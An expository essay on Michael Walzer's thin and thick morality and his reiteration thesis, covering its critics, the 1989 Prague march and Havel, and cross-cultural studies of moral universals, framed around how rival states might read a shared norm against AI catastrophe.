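# Walzer on thin and thick morality, and how rival states read a shared norm against AI catastrophe

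## What Walzer claims about thin and thick morality

Michael Walzer is an American political philosopher, best known for *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and for *Spheres of Justice*, a theory of how societies distribute the things they value. He developed a distinction between thick and thin morality in lectures in 1989 and a short book in 1994. Thick morality is the full moral outlook of a particular society, tied to its history, language and institutions. Thin morality is the few moral demands, mostly prohibitions, that people in very different societies recognise in one another. Walzer also calls the two "maximal" and "minimal".

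Many philosophers accept some distinction of this kind, but Walzer's own contribution is an account of how the two relate. He holds that thin morality consists of features that recur within thick moralities. This departs from the usual picture, in which thin morality is a separate, neutral foundation on which each society builds. This report calls Walzer's view the reiteration thesis, after his word for the recurrence.

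The thesis matters wherever governments with different moral outlooks profess the same rule. Older examples concern human rights, avoiding nuclear war and security against cyber attack. A newer one is the rule that no state may let artificial intelligence cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death that AI causes or enables, or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. If Walzer is right, states that accept such a rule hold similar commitments, each as part of a larger morality that the others do not share. If thin morality is instead a foundation, the rule gives them a common starting point for further agreement.

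### One law for all, or many liberations

In *Nation and Universe*, the text of his two Tanner Lectures at Oxford, Walzer (1989) begins with religion, finding two kinds of universalism in the Hebrew Bible. He calls the more familiar kind covering-law universalism. On this view, because there is one God, there can be only one law, one justice and one right way to live, and these hold for every people, even those that have not yet heard of them. In Isaiah, for example, Israel is a light to the nations, and many peoples eventually climb the same mountain.

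The view also has later secular versions. Kipling's English build roads and bridges for the peoples they rule, until those peoples learn to serve the Lord unaided. Marx thought that England acted from vile motives in India but still advanced historical progress there. In all these versions, some people already have what everyone will eventually accept. That gives them confidence and lowers the worth of everyone else's history, which counts only insofar as it leads towards theirs.

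Walzer takes the rival view from the prophet Amos, where God says he brought the Israelites out of Egypt, but also the Philistines from Caphtor and the Syrians from Kir. On Walzer's reading, each oppressed people has its own liberation, rather than a share in a single liberation of all humanity, at the hands of a God who presumably hates oppression wherever he finds it. Nothing in the passage suggests that the Philistines' exodus ended in a covenant like Israel's, or that the three peoples have the same laws or should have them. Under what Walzer calls reiterative universalism, each people makes its own morality, and what is universal appears in the repetition.

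Walzer concedes that this view can be restated as a universal covering law, such as "oppression is always wrong" or "every liberation has value." But people learn such laws by dealing with other peoples, one case after another, and the laws leave most of the content open. For example, the right of every people to determine its own life is universal, but it has little content because it cannot specify what any people will decide without making the decision pointless.

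Walzer argues that different moralities resemble one another because people make them in response to recurring experiences, above all oppression, vulnerability and the exercise of power. A morality has to fit these experiences, which force people to justify themselves and to ask one another for help. People who make moralities also learn from one another, and Walzer compares them to writers who borrow a plot to strengthen their own work.

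Walzer rejects a compromise proposed by the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire, in which societies may differ over sexual morality, family and friendship, while reason leads them all towards the same principles of justice. Walzer answers that the two areas can't be separated. In most of the societies that anthropologists study, the rules of kinship settle who inherits, who lives with whom and who has power over whom. Those are already rules of distribution, so very little remains for a separate, universal code of justice to govern. Comparing societies, he finds many overlapping sets of principles with a family resemblance, all recognizable as principles of justice, but no single set at the core of every morality.

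As an analogy, Walzer imagines a hundred architects from different times and places, each designing the same sort of building, such as a home, a temple or a school. Each tries to get the building right, but they are not all looking for a single perfect design that would make further designs unnecessary. In principle, all hundred could succeed with radically different buildings, because they understand study, prayer and domestic life differently. Yet they all build for human beings, so certain features recur, and critics can draw on theories about those features.

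Walzer does not name the features that all buildings share, but a roof and a way in would be safe guesses. The moral minimum is supposed to be like this list. People notice the shared features after seeing many buildings, rather than starting with a roof and a way in and adding details until they have a school. The list is enough to condemn a school that children cannot enter, but it is little help to anyone who has to build one.

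The analogy with schools and temples is weak in one respect that matters between states, because nations sometimes destroy their neighbors and schools usually don't. In the second lecture, which deals with such acts, Walzer judges nations chiefly by their conduct towards other nations, above all towards the next people to claim nationhood, and much less by their internal life. He admits that this is also a way of ranking nations, and that nations that insist on ranking others come out low. So the reiteration thesis allows condemnation, but it reserves the firmest condemnation for a narrow range of acts, chiefly those that deny other people the power to make a life of their own.

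### Thick from the beginning

In *Thick and Thin*, Walzer (1994) moves the argument from nations to moral words. He took "thick" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, whose "thick description" records an action together with its local meanings. Thick moral argument is full of references that only insiders understand, and thin argument is the part outsiders can still follow.

Walzer holds that the word "justice" has both a thin and a thick meaning. Readers today readily agree with Deuteronomy's command to pursue justice because each of them supplies a modern understanding of the term. If a scholar reconstructs what the ancient author meant, agreement becomes harder, and some readers may find the result too alien to respond to at all, though they will still see that it describes justice. Walzer also cites Isaiah's complaint about "grinding the face of the poor." Everyone who hears it knows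 that Isaiah is describing a wrong, but the same listeners disagree about what would count as treating the poor justly.

Walzer argues that the thin meaning is part of the thick one and shares its idiom and history, so people do not have two separate moralities to choose between as the occasion demands. The thin meaning appears on its own only in a crisis or a political confrontation, as when marchers in Prague in 1989 carried signs that television viewers far away could understand at once. Once the crisis is over and the same people have to design a health service, they go back to arguing in terms that fit their own country.

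In a 1987 book, Walzer described a core morality that different cultures elaborate in different ways. He preferred "elaborate" to the philosophers' usual "adapt" because it credits each culture with more freedom. By 1994 he thought both words wrongly implied that every society starts with the same few principles, a thin morality that thickens over time. He now argued that morality is "thick from the beginning". People first have a whole way of life, and under pressure they find that some part of it makes sense to strangers.

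Walzer's claim that morality starts out thick is hard to check as history, since no record exists of anyone's first morality. It is easier to test as an account of how moral words work. When people are asked what justice demands, they answer in terms of their courts, their scriptures, their taxes and their grandparents' grievances. Stating a thin version takes effort, and people seldom do it unless they want strangers to hear them.

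Walzer expects thin morality to consist mostly of prohibitions, and he lists rules against murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny. His Tanner Lectures offer a reason. There are many kinds of good life, which people elaborate into doctrines and institutions, but Walzer suggests that evil is more uniform. People commit it constantly, yet almost nobody builds a theory of it, and those who do evil usually claim to be doing good. If that is right, strangers should find it much easier to agree on what they condemn than on what they want.

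Justifications of evil always take a moral form, so the thick morality that contains the prohibition can also supply the excuse for breaking it. A government can sincerely condemn oppression and still describe its own conduct as liberation. Walzer calls this the central problem of moral creativity. His remedy is conceptual, and he says he has little to offer about practical constraints.

Walzer describes the moral minimum as "morality close to the bone" and observes that thinness and intensity go together. When someone refuses a minimal demand, people repeat it with passion. Thick moral argument brings in qualifications and compromises. A five-word treaty slogan differs from a five-month budget debate in much the same way, and its brevity doesn't mean people care less about it.

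Walzer writes that the moral minimum "simply designates some reiterated features of particular thick or maximal moralities". One could compile it by listing the occasions on which people have taken up the cause of distant strangers, cataloguing the responses, and looking for what they have in common. The result would be a set of standards for judging every society, and a regime that violated them would be deficient, so Walzer is not a relativist about torture. But the list would still be written in a particular society's moral language. He expects late twentieth-century Americans and Europeans to write it as a list of rights, because rights are the idiom of their own thick morality, and he assumes that others can translate it.

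Nobody can derive a complete politics from the moral minimum either. When Walzer criticises tyranny, he soon ends up defending social democracy, which plenty of other opponents of tyranny reject. Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, a review of the second edition of *Thick and Thin* (Walzer 2019), quotes his statement that values such as social democracy and market freedom need a defence "on their own terms". Arguments for these values will probably include the moral minimum, but they cannot be derived from it. The second edition also adds a preface and an afterword that connect the argument with his work on war.

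### A foundation, a procedure or a recurring feature

Three accounts of the relation between thin and thick are in competition, and Walzer defines his own against the other two.

On the foundational account, philosophers first establish the moral minimum, then build on it, hoping to reach a complete theory of how to live that they can use to judge every actual society. This is attractive because people agree so readily about "truth" and "justice" that a larger agreement seems possible. Walzer likens the ambition to Minimal Art, a movement among American painters who wanted art to be "objective and unexpressive". A moral rule of that kind would serve no particular interest and bear no mark of where it came from, so it could belong to everyone.

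Walzer thinks that no such rule exists, and that the complete code philosophers hope to build from it would be "a kind of moral Esperanto". Esperanto's inventor offered it as a neutral second language for the world, but it is far closer to the European languages than to any others. Walzer argues that anyone who writes down the minimum similarly has to use the idiom of some thick morality, because there is no neutral moral language.

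Another of Walzer's reasons is that humanity, unlike a society, has no memory of a common life, and hence no customs, festivals, or shared understanding of what is worth having. Somebody would have to impose a single thick morality on all of humanity. In the earlier lectures, Walzer had imagined a universal state with Esperanto as its language and an "Esperanto-like code" as its morality, but he thought it more likely that weaker nations would experience universalism as something stronger nations forced on them.

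A defender of foundations can answer the point about language by saying that an accent in every moral statement does not rule out something independent behind the statements. Engineers in Lagos and Osaka calculate the load on a bridge in different languages, but the language does not affect whether the bridge stands. To support the reiteration thesis, Walzer needs the stronger claim that the moral content itself changes from one thick morality to another. His evidence for that claim comes from cases, and the best is the idea of respect, discussed below.

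The main proponent of the procedural account is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. On this account, thin morality is a set of rules for arguing, and a thick morality is whatever people produce by arguing under those rules. The rules exclude force, fraud, fear and flattery. Everyone may speak, challenge and reopen the question, but speakers may press only those interests that all could accept as a general norm. The proposal seems to leave each people free, since it fixes only how they decide. Walzer calls it ingenious but denies that it is minimal.

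Walzer objects that the rules already contain a way of life. In the passage that Law & Liberty quotes, the speakers must acknowledge one another's equality, claim rights of free speech and practise tolerance. People who do this have accepted most of a liberal or social democracy before the discussion begins. A devout monarchist or a loyal member of a ruling party could not take part without first giving up much of what they came to defend.

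In *A Critique of Philosophical Conversation*, Walzer argues that a philosopher who designs an ideal conversation decides in advance much of what the speakers were supposed to settle. The designer has to prevent bad agreements, which come from inequality and misinformation, and bad disagreements, which come from clashing interests and values. So the designer makes the speakers equal, although whether people ought to be equal is one of the questions the conversation was supposed to settle. Next, the designer gives them all the same facts about how their society works, but experts dispute those facts. Some hold that capitalist markets support democracy, others that market inequality undermines it, and choosing between them in advance goes a long way towards deciding what the speakers will call a just distribution. Finally, the designer removes the speakers' particular interests or forbids them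 to press any. Agreement is then certain, so the conversation is hardly needed.

Walzer finds the same circularity in two American theorists. John Rawls has people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. But he assumes they will think of a life as something one plans, an idea with a particular history that nobody behind the veil could question. Bruce Ackerman's imagined dialogues include a policewoman who strikes out any claim that one way of life is better than another. Walzer also cites the everyday example of professional philosophers, who almost never agree even though they come fairly close to Habermas's conditions. They regard one another as rough equals, have much the same information and try to argue in general terms.

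As Walzer reports it, Habermas defends the demand to speak in general terms by saying that it comes before any theory and that people who argue with one another already accept it. Walzer replies that the demand has a theoretical purpose, to rule out bargaining and compromise, and that much actual talk consists of both. These must make up most of the talk between governments. Walzer's charge seems right about equality and about the ban on pressing one's own interests. It is weaker against the ban on force and fraud, since his own list of things that people condemn nearly everywhere includes oppression and deceit. A procedure that banned only force and fraud might be thin by his standards, but it would no longer generate much.

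A procedure that generates thick moralities also has to come before them, and Walzer gave up that view of the order when he dropped the idea of a common core.

The remaining account, the recurring feature, is more modest than its rivals. People from different societies can act together for a while against something they all recognise as wrong, then return to the arguments within their own societies. Walzer calls the result a limited solidarity and thinks it is enough. The political theorist Peri Roberts describes this as a move from a thick covering-law universalism to a thin reiterative kind, and defines thin universalism as a commitment to the possibility that some basic principles apply everywhere. Saying that principles apply everywhere is a stronger claim than saying that they recur, and Walzer's critics have focused on that difference.

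### What a shared norm looks like on this account

Philosophers can still abstract a short universal code from the many moralities, as the legal theorist H. L. A. Hart did, but there will never be one correct wording of it. "Every statement is also an interpretation," Walzer writes, and it carries the philosophy of the person who states it and the culture of the language they use.

Walzer's worked example is respect. Suppose that everyone accepts the principle that human beings are entitled to equal respect. People in every part of the world have experienced the humiliation behind this principle, through conquest, slavery or treatment as outcasts. They respond in the terms of their own morality, so the idea has many names, including honour, dignity, standing, recognition and esteem. These may all be the same thing when described abstractly enough, but Walzer observes that they are very different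 in daily life, and that nobody could treat everyone in accordance with all of them. A public apology may restore a family's honour without improving its standing in court. Two governments could sign a declaration of equal respect, keep it faithfully as each understands it, and each conclude that the other had broken it. Defenders of the foundational view have to explain away these differences, which go beyond wording.

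A thick reading of a shared norm is what the norm comes to mean when a particular tradition or government interprets it in its own terms. The easiest mistake is to take one's own thick reading for the norm itself. Walzer's example is Jean-Paul Sartre, who bravely supported Algeria's war of independence against his own country. Sartre believed that the Algerian nationalists shared the French left's morality and politics and would build the just society it wanted. He and the nationalists both wanted liberation, but as far as Walzer can tell from Sartre's writings, it never occurred to him that they might intend to do something different with it.

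Thick readings do not excuse everything. Walzer thinks that people who know what moral effort involves can usually tell when others are only pretending to make it, and he cites the conduct of British officials towards Irish peasants during the famine of 1845 to 1849. A government that understands a norm in its own way therefore differs from one that professes the norm and does nothing. Telling them apart requires knowing something about what the government takes the norm to mean, which can't be learned from the shared wording.

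### Four questions to put to each case

The four questions below are this reference's own, as Walzer offers no checklist for comparing thick readings. They divide a norm into the parts on which readings can differ. The example used here is two imaginary peoples who live along the same river and both forbid anyone to poison it.

1. Why is the harm wrong? The people upstream hold the river sacred and regard poisoning it as an offence against their ancestors. The people downstream think that everyone who drinks from it has a right to clean water.

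2. What counts as the harm? Upstream, a foreign ritual performed in the water defiles the river as surely as arsenic would. Downstream, only a substance that makes people ill is a poison, and the waste from the upstream dye works qualifies.

3. What may be given up to prevent it? The downstream people would close every dye works on the river tomorrow. The upstream people live by dyeing, and would sooner dig the others a well.

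4. Who judges that it has occurred? Downstream they want a joint commission with the power to take samples on both banks. Upstream the priests have always decided when the river is unclean, and they will not hand that office to strangers with bottles.

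## The Prague march of 1989 and the objections to Walzer's thesis

Walzer opens *Thick and Thin* with a television news clip from late 1989. People are marching through Prague against the communist government that has ruled Czechoslovakia since 1948. Some carry signs that say only "Truth", and others carry signs that say only "Justice". Walzer knew at once what the signs meant, and he assumes that everyone else who saw the clip did too. He felt that he could have picked up a sign and walked along, although he knew little about Czech culture and had never lived through what the marchers had. He then tries to explain how this was possible.

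### What the signs meant to strangers

In Walzer's account of the thin meaning, the marchers wanted their leaders to stop lying to them, and they wanted newspapers they could believe. They were not taking a side in the philosophical dispute over whether a statement is true because it matches the facts, because it fits with other statements, or because people come to agree on it. Their signs were compatible with all three theories, though not with a theory on which no statement can be true. By "justice" they meant what Walzer calls "common, garden variety justice": an end to arbitrary arrests, the same law for everyone, and no more privileges for the party elite.

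Distant viewers remember a tyranny of their own, or have heard stories about one, and Walzer says they march in spirit with the people of Prague. But he adds that they have their own parade, because they also give the two words meanings from home. An American may think of jury trials when she sees "Justice", while a Swede may think of pensions. *Thick and Thin, Michael Walzer*, a review of the book in the Catholic magazine Commonweal, says that in practice outsiders can respond when Chinese or Polish people demand freedom and truth, but can't tell them how to provide health care.

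One man's reaction to a news clip is weak evidence, and Walzer didn't ask other viewers what they had understood. He admits that Prague is culturally close to an American professor, and he invites readers to imagine the same signs in Rangoon or Beijing. Those cases are easy to imagine because crowds had filled Rangoon in 1988 and Beijing in the spring of 1989, and soldiers had fired on both.

A more serious difficulty is that the viewers already knew whom the marchers opposed. The word "Truth" on a placard conveys very little by itself. The Soviet and Slovak communist parties each published a newspaper named *Pravda*, which means "truth", and a loyal party member could have carried the same sign to a different rally. Walzer's viewers recognised the word together with the occasion. This fits his claim that thin morality appears in crises, but it also means that the word may no longer convey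 a shared meaning once the occasion has passed.

The demand itself did recur. In October 1986 a declaration marked thirty years since the failed Hungarian revolution. The declaration, as quoted in the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *Light From the East*, says that workers, students and soldiers had stormed the radio building in Budapest because they were "fed up with the official lies". It then lists what the Hungarians really wanted, including neutrality. A stranger can share the anger about the lies without having a view on whether Hungary should be neutral.

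### What "truth" already meant in Prague

Walzer mentions the Czech background only once, when he writes that no vision of justice rooted in, say, "Hussite religious radicalism" moved the marchers. He may be right about justice, but "truth" has a longer history in Prague than he acknowledges.

Jan Hus was a priest who preached Church reform at Prague's Bethlehem Chapel. A church council condemned him as a heretic in 1415 and had him burned. His followers, the Hussites, then fought off several crusades. Czechs remember him as a man who would not recant what he believed true. When Tomáš Masaryk became the first president of independent Czechoslovakia in 1918, the new state adopted the motto "Truth prevails", which Czechs associate with Hus. A marcher who wrote "Truth" on a piece of cardboard was using a word from that motto.

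The playwright Václav Havel, who led the revolution of 1989, had given the word a further meaning in his essay *The Power of the Powerless* (1978). Havel describes a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. The greengrocer doesn't care whether the workers unite. He displays the sign because everybody does, and to show the authorities that he is obedient and wants to be left alone. Havel calls this living within a lie. If the greengrocer takes the sign down and begins to say what he thinks, he is trying to live in truth, and he can expect to lose his job as shop manager and his children's chance of a university place.

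Official lying is wrong on both Walzer's thin version and Havel's thick one, but the two differ on each of the four questions set out earlier. On the thin version, the liars are officials and editors, and they wrong the people who hear their lies. Havel thinks lying also damages those who repeat the lies, and he counts the greengrocer and nearly everyone else among the liars. A viewer in Chicago can oppose official lies in Prague without giving anything up, but Havel asks people to sacrifice their careers. The viewer would probably leave it to a free press and the courts to decide who had lied, while Havel leaves it first to each person's conscience.

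None of this made the marchers hard to understand from abroad, and some of them may never have read Havel. He and his allies could also speak in terms meant for outsiders. A photograph in The New York Review of Books' *Love and Truth* shows him and other members of Charter 77 addressing a crowd in Prague in December 1988, on the fortieth anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Charter 77 was a movement that pressed the government to honour the human rights agreements it had signed.

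In Poland, the trade union Solidarity had shown the whole region how a society could organise itself and negotiate a way out of communism. According to another essay in The New York Review of Books, it is doubtful that Solidarity would have existed without the Polish pope's visit to his country a little over a year before. The Polish movement therefore drew on loyalty to Rome, while the Czechs had a national hero whom the Roman Church had burned. Polish and Czech protesters still made much the same demands of their governments, and they could hardly have taken them from one shared religious tradition. This is better evidence for the reiteration thesis than Walzer's own reaction to the television news.

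### Whether recognition needs an outside standard

Walzer says that people see the same feature in two different moralities. A critic can reply that calling two things the same requires a standard for comparing them, and that this standard can't belong to either morality. If so, recognising the shared feature requires the foundation that Walzer wanted to do without.

Walzer answers in *Nation and Universe* that recognition is "additive and inductive" and needs no external standpoint. People begin with their own morality, encounter other moralities, and notice one likeness after another. He finds a family resemblance among principles of justice, like that among relatives who are recognizably related even though some may share a nose, others a chin, and no single feature is common to all. His best example is a mother who has a special concern for her own children and can see that another couple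 has the same concern for theirs, even if what the couple does is quite different. She can also see when parents have no real concern and neglect their children. To make these judgments, she needs to know what it is to care for a child, which she learned at home.

This seems right about how people come to recognise one another, but it can mislead them. The mother decides which likenesses matter by her own standards, so she may see concern where there is something else, or miss it where it takes a form she has never met. Bruce Haddock makes this point in *Principles and Political Order* (Haddock, Roberts and Sutch, 2006), a collection of essays on thin universalism that reprints Walzer's lectures. He writes that people are likely to empathise with a distorted version of another culture's practice, seen from their own partial point of view.

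In the same collection, Peri Roberts asks why the overlap exists. If it is "a happy accident", it can't justify anything, and if there is a good reason for it, that reason matters more than the overlap. Roberts looks for the reason in what people must assume when they argue about how to act. An argument has to start from assumptions that hold for the people it addresses. We can assume that members of a family love each other and will make sacrifices in a crisis, but it would be foolish to assume this about strangers. An argument addressed to everyone would therefore have to rest on assumptions so minimal that no culture could consistently deny them.

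Roberts takes two candidates from other philosophers. John Rawls assumes that a society is a fair system of cooperation and that a person is someone who can take part in social life. Onora O'Neill assumes less, only that there are people who may affect one another and may not agree, and that each can follow some form of social life and pursue some ends. Roberts concedes that a satisfactory account is hard to find, and that the project may fail without one. Rawls's version looks open to Walzer's complaint about ideal conversations, because people disagree about what is fair. O'Neill's avoids this, but it is less clear how much anyone can derive from it.

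Walzer can also deny that the overlap between moralities must be either an accident or a matter of principle, since the recurring experiences to which moralities respond would be a cause of it. But such a cause would not give a torturer any reason to stop.

Haddock presses this point hardest. He thinks Walzer describes how arguments arise within cultures but not whether they are any good, so the social critic becomes a social commentator. Children who live in virtual slavery will move someone with Walzer's values, but childhood means different things in different cultures, and Haddock thinks Walzer has no robust language of children's rights to offer people whose values differ. He also thinks feelings can't fill the gap because, as in his example of being in love with a psychopath, they can be misplaced.

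Haddock instead proposes a "weak" foundation, made up of what anyone who thinks hard about a practical dilemma already presupposes, for example that human beings can have a sense of justice. He concedes that these presuppositions are too weak to yield institutions and don't motivate anyone to act. Walzer can fairly reply that an argument has to persuade a particular person. A torturer's own religion or legal code usually contains something against torture, and citing it is more likely to persuade him than citing the presuppositions of practical reason. But this reply works only where the torturer's morality does contain something against torture.

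### The word "deficient"

Walzer writes that a morality whose followers could not respond to other people's pain and oppression would be "a deficient morality". Calling a morality deficient implies a standard, and if every morality must meet the same standard, that standard looks like a covering law.

Walzer had criticised Stuart Hampshire for a similar step. Hampshire's compromise lets customs vary only as long as they do not cause "evident and avoidable unhappiness" or offend accepted principles of fairness. Hampshire compares the customs to the grammars of different languages, and the limits on them to a deep structure that all languages are presumed to share. Walzer objects that a deep structure makes languages what they are and does not regulate them. If linguists discovered a language without it, they would have to give up their claim about all languages rather than correct the speakers.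 If Hampshire discovered a morality without his principles of fairness, he would presumably want to correct it.

The same test applies to Walzer. Suppose an anthropologist found a people whose morality had no response at all to a stranger's cry for help. If the moral minimum were only a record of what recurs across moralities, Walzer would have to remove that response from it. Instead he would call the people's morality deficient, so his minimum is also a standard for judging moralities.

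Walzer has two good replies. First, he had already conceded that his view could be put as a covering law, though one "of a special sort". Second, he claims far less than Hampshire. To return to Walzer's architects, a critic can call a roofless house deficient without having a blueprint for the perfect house. Similarly, a morality has to meet the occasions that give rise to it, and one that doesn't address oppression fails to do so.

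Walzer still has to concede something to the objection. Anyone who condemns the roofless house is applying an idea of what all houses are for. Walzer likewise holds every morality to at least one standard, so he can't also say that thin morality is only a description of common features. He keeps his claims about where the standard comes from, its lack of neutral wording, and how little it settles. Those are the parts of the thesis that matter for how governments read a shared rule.

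Sutch (2009), in *International justice and the reform of global governance*, offers a different solution. Early critics of *Just and Unjust Wars*, among them Charles Beitz, David Luban and Gerald Doppelt, attacked Walzer for resting the rights to life and liberty on a sense of what it means to be human. They thought this was ordinary liberal universalism, which a defender of separate communities had no right to rely on. Sutch reads the idea of reiteration as Walzer's eventual answer. He then argues that thin norms can change their status through use. When crises were rare, people made a thin judgment and went back to their ordinary lives. Now that massacres, civil wars and refugees have become a regular part of politics, people make such judgments so often that the norms are becoming freestanding and give reasons of their own, whatever their origins.

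Walzer wrote in 1994 that the moral minimum was not a freestanding morality. Sutch presents his own view as what Walzer must be claiming if his later proposals for reforming international society are to make sense. The argument is therefore more Sutch's than Walzer's, but it shows that one can reject a foundation at the start and still expect some common rules to become independent of the traditions they came from.

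### Slaves and heretics

The objections so far grant that the minimum recurs. The reviewer in Law & Liberty doubts this and finds Walzer "too sanguine". Many cultures have permitted slavery, the brutal treatment of conquered enemies, and deep divisions of class or caste. In his 2019 preface, Walzer names heretics, apostates and infidels as victims of religious zealotry, and says that such zealotry is open to a thin critique. The reviewer asks whether anyone can find the basis for that critique inside the religions that produced the zealots. He proposes arguing that every human being has a root inviolability, and treating natural rights as prior to all ways of life.

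Part of the answer is that a rule can recur even where people break it or make exceptions to it. The council that burned Hus had a commandment against murder, as Hus did, but it did not regard executing a heretic as murder. The two sides disagreed about whom the commandment protected, and Hus's followers could accuse the council of breaking a rule it professed. In his afterword to the 2019 edition, Walzer similarly says of war that all sides know the rules even when they break them, and that the value of stopping massacres and protecting non-combatants appears "in every religion and every high civilization".

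Slavery is a harder case for Walzer, because the Roman jurists whom Haddock discusses noted that it had flourished in every community they knew of. If thin morality were simply whatever turns up everywhere, it would have included slavery for much of history. But the jurists also wrote that slavery was contrary to the law of nature, under which all people are born free. This gives Walzer some support, because a slave-owning legal tradition recognized what was wrong with slavery, but it supports Haddock more, because the jurists appealed to something above common practice.

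To compile the moral minimum, Walzer has to choose among the things that recur, and he does so by collecting complaints and the responses to them rather than customs. He points out that the Israelites in Egypt cried out "by reason of the bondage", which suggests that they already had some idea of a free life. He adds that anyone can claim such a life, however a society distributes it.

But the Israelites, who told the story of that cry, also had laws that let them buy slaves from the nations around them. The recurring complaint may be "you must not enslave us", and getting from there to "nobody may enslave anyone" takes a further step. Amos took a step of this kind when he reminded the Israelites that God had rescued the Philistines too. Some traditions took it late, often under outside pressure. So the reviewer is right that recurrence alone doesn't establish the universal prohibition. Walzer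 can answer that people have usually taken the step by drawing on their own tradition, as Amos did. Walzer's examples can't settle whether that holds widely, which is a question for anthropologists and historians.

### Whose understanding is shared

Another worry is that the powerful determine a society's morality. If priests and landlords teach everyone that the poor deserve their lot, that view becomes the society's shared understanding, and a theorist who defers to it sides with the priests and landlords.

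The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this kind of worry in his 1983 review of *Spheres of Justice*. Walzer argues there that a society should distribute each good according to what the good means to its members. Dworkin objected that a caste system would then be just wherever tradition supports it. He added that people often have no shared understanding to follow. Americans disagree about what justice requires in medical care, so an appeal to what medicine means to Americans can't decide the matter. Walzer holds in the book that a just society must be faithful to such disagreements and give people institutions in which to express them. He would allow a visitor to argue with villagers who live under a caste system, but not to overrule them if they really accept it.

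The philosopher Joshua Cohen (1986) turned the question of how the visitor would know what people accept into a dilemma for Walzer. If Walzer finds a society's values by looking at its practices, the values will match the practices and he can't use them to criticise the society. If he looks for the values elsewhere, it is unclear what evidence he has that the society holds them. Joseph Raz (1991) raised a related objection to Walzer's account of moral argument as interpretation. Someone can fully understand what a practice means to the people who follow it and still ask whether those people ought to follow it. According to Haddock, Judith Shklar thought that Walzer failed to take seriously the damage cultures do to their own members, because he treated a group's self-determination as if it were a person's autonomy.

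Walzer's main reply is that no morality can serve "the interests of oppressors alone". He accepts that existing moralities often conceal oppression. But rulers have to justify themselves in terms that other people can follow, and those people can then use the same terms to criticize them. If a king claims to protect the weak, for example, the weak can complain when he fails to do so. Some people have learned from their subordination to expect little, so Walzer adds that officials should treat them according to the ideal standards of their own way of life, and not merely according to what they ask for.

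The reply fits Prague well. The Communist Party had promised equality, and the marchers objected to the privileges of its elite, so they could accuse it of breaking its own promise. The reply fits less well where the official doctrine openly endorses inequality, as with caste. Walzer says that moral making provides principles for the oppressed "sooner or later", so no delay could prove him wrong, and principles that come too late don't help someone who is born into the lowest caste and dies in it. The reply also doesn't address Cohen's dilemma, because Walzer still has to show which of the many things people say and do express the society's values.

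### A society's morality and a government's reading

Havel's greengrocer shows how easily an observer could get this wrong. The slogans in Prague shop windows in 1978 were good evidence of what the government wanted people to display, but an observer who counted them would have concluded that Czech shopkeepers wanted the workers of the world to unite.

A society's thick morality is found in its stories, religion, law and family life, and in its quarrels about them, and no single body has the authority to state it. A government, by contrast, states its official reading of a norm in laws, speeches and diplomatic texts, and can change that reading within a week. It draws on the society's morality because it needs words its people will recognise, but it selects from that morality and may contradict much of it. Walzer notices something like this when he writes about national leaders and "the intellectuals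 they enlist", who supply moral reasons for a pursuit of power. He doesn't develop it into a distinction, and the reviewer in Law & Liberty complains that he leaves unclear whether a "culture" is a people, a tribe, a religion or a way of life. A state is different from all of these, and most states contain several of them.

In Czechoslovakia the two readings drew on the same material. The communist government kept "Truth prevails" as the national motto. In the 1950s it rebuilt the Bethlehem Chapel, where Hus had preached, and its education minister, Zdeněk Nejedlý, presented the Hussites as forerunners of communism. This interpretation of Czech history had some basis, because some Hussites had held their goods in common. Havel and the marchers came to the opposite conclusion about the government.

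When a government signs a declaration, its signature and the accompanying speeches are evidence of how officials read the norm. Evidence of how the society reads it has to come from other sources, such as sermons, novels, court cases, surveys and protests. Under an authoritarian government, much of this evidence is missing or unreliable because people who disagree have good reason to keep quiet, and their silence looks the same as agreement. Disagreement is more visible in a democracy, but its negotiators may still speak for a party that half the voters opposed.

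Official readings can also end abruptly. On 29 December 1989 the Federal Assembly, most of whose members owed their seats to the Communist Party, elected Havel president, and he took office under the same motto as his communist predecessors.

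## Does a norm against human extinction recur across societies?

Walzer's thesis includes the empirical claim that some moral demands recur in societies with very different histories. Anthropologists' records of what people in such societies praise and condemn let us check this claim. A norm against human extinction is harder to check this way, because most of the people in those records had no means of destroying humanity.

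### Seven rules in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested morality-as-cooperation, the theory that moral rules are solutions to problems of cooperation that arise wherever people live together. They used game theory, the mathematical study of how one person's best choice depends on other people's choices, to derive seven kinds of behaviour that every society should regard as good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property.

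Their evidence came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, which are detailed descriptions of a society by someone who has lived in it. They used a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions, designed to limit how many had copied their customs from one another. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages, and at least one trained ethnographer who knew the language had stayed for more than a year.

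Searches for passages on ethics and norms produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read them all and noted whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The readers often disagreed about whether a paragraph contained a moral judgement, and settled those cases by discussion, but they never disagreed about whether a judgement was favourable.

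Of the 962 moral judgements, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed the thief was not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described respect for property as good.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies. They listed words that go with each behaviour, such as "fealty" for deference and "mediator" for fairness, and had a program count those words in 9,653 paragraphs on ethics. They also ran the program on paragraphs that people had already read, which showed that it overcounts badly. Human readers had found family values in 138 of those paragraphs, while the program flagged 579, 469 of them wrongly.

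The table gives the share of societies in which each study found the behaviour praised. The computer's figures are the shares in which it predicted praise. The figures for bravery are not quite comparable, because the later study also counted generosity.

| Behaviour | Curry and colleagues, 60 societies, read by people | Alfano and colleagues, same 60, read by computer | Alfano and colleagues, all 256, read by computer |
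|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% | 85% | 78% |
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Deferring to superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Being brave | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15% | 58% | 47% |

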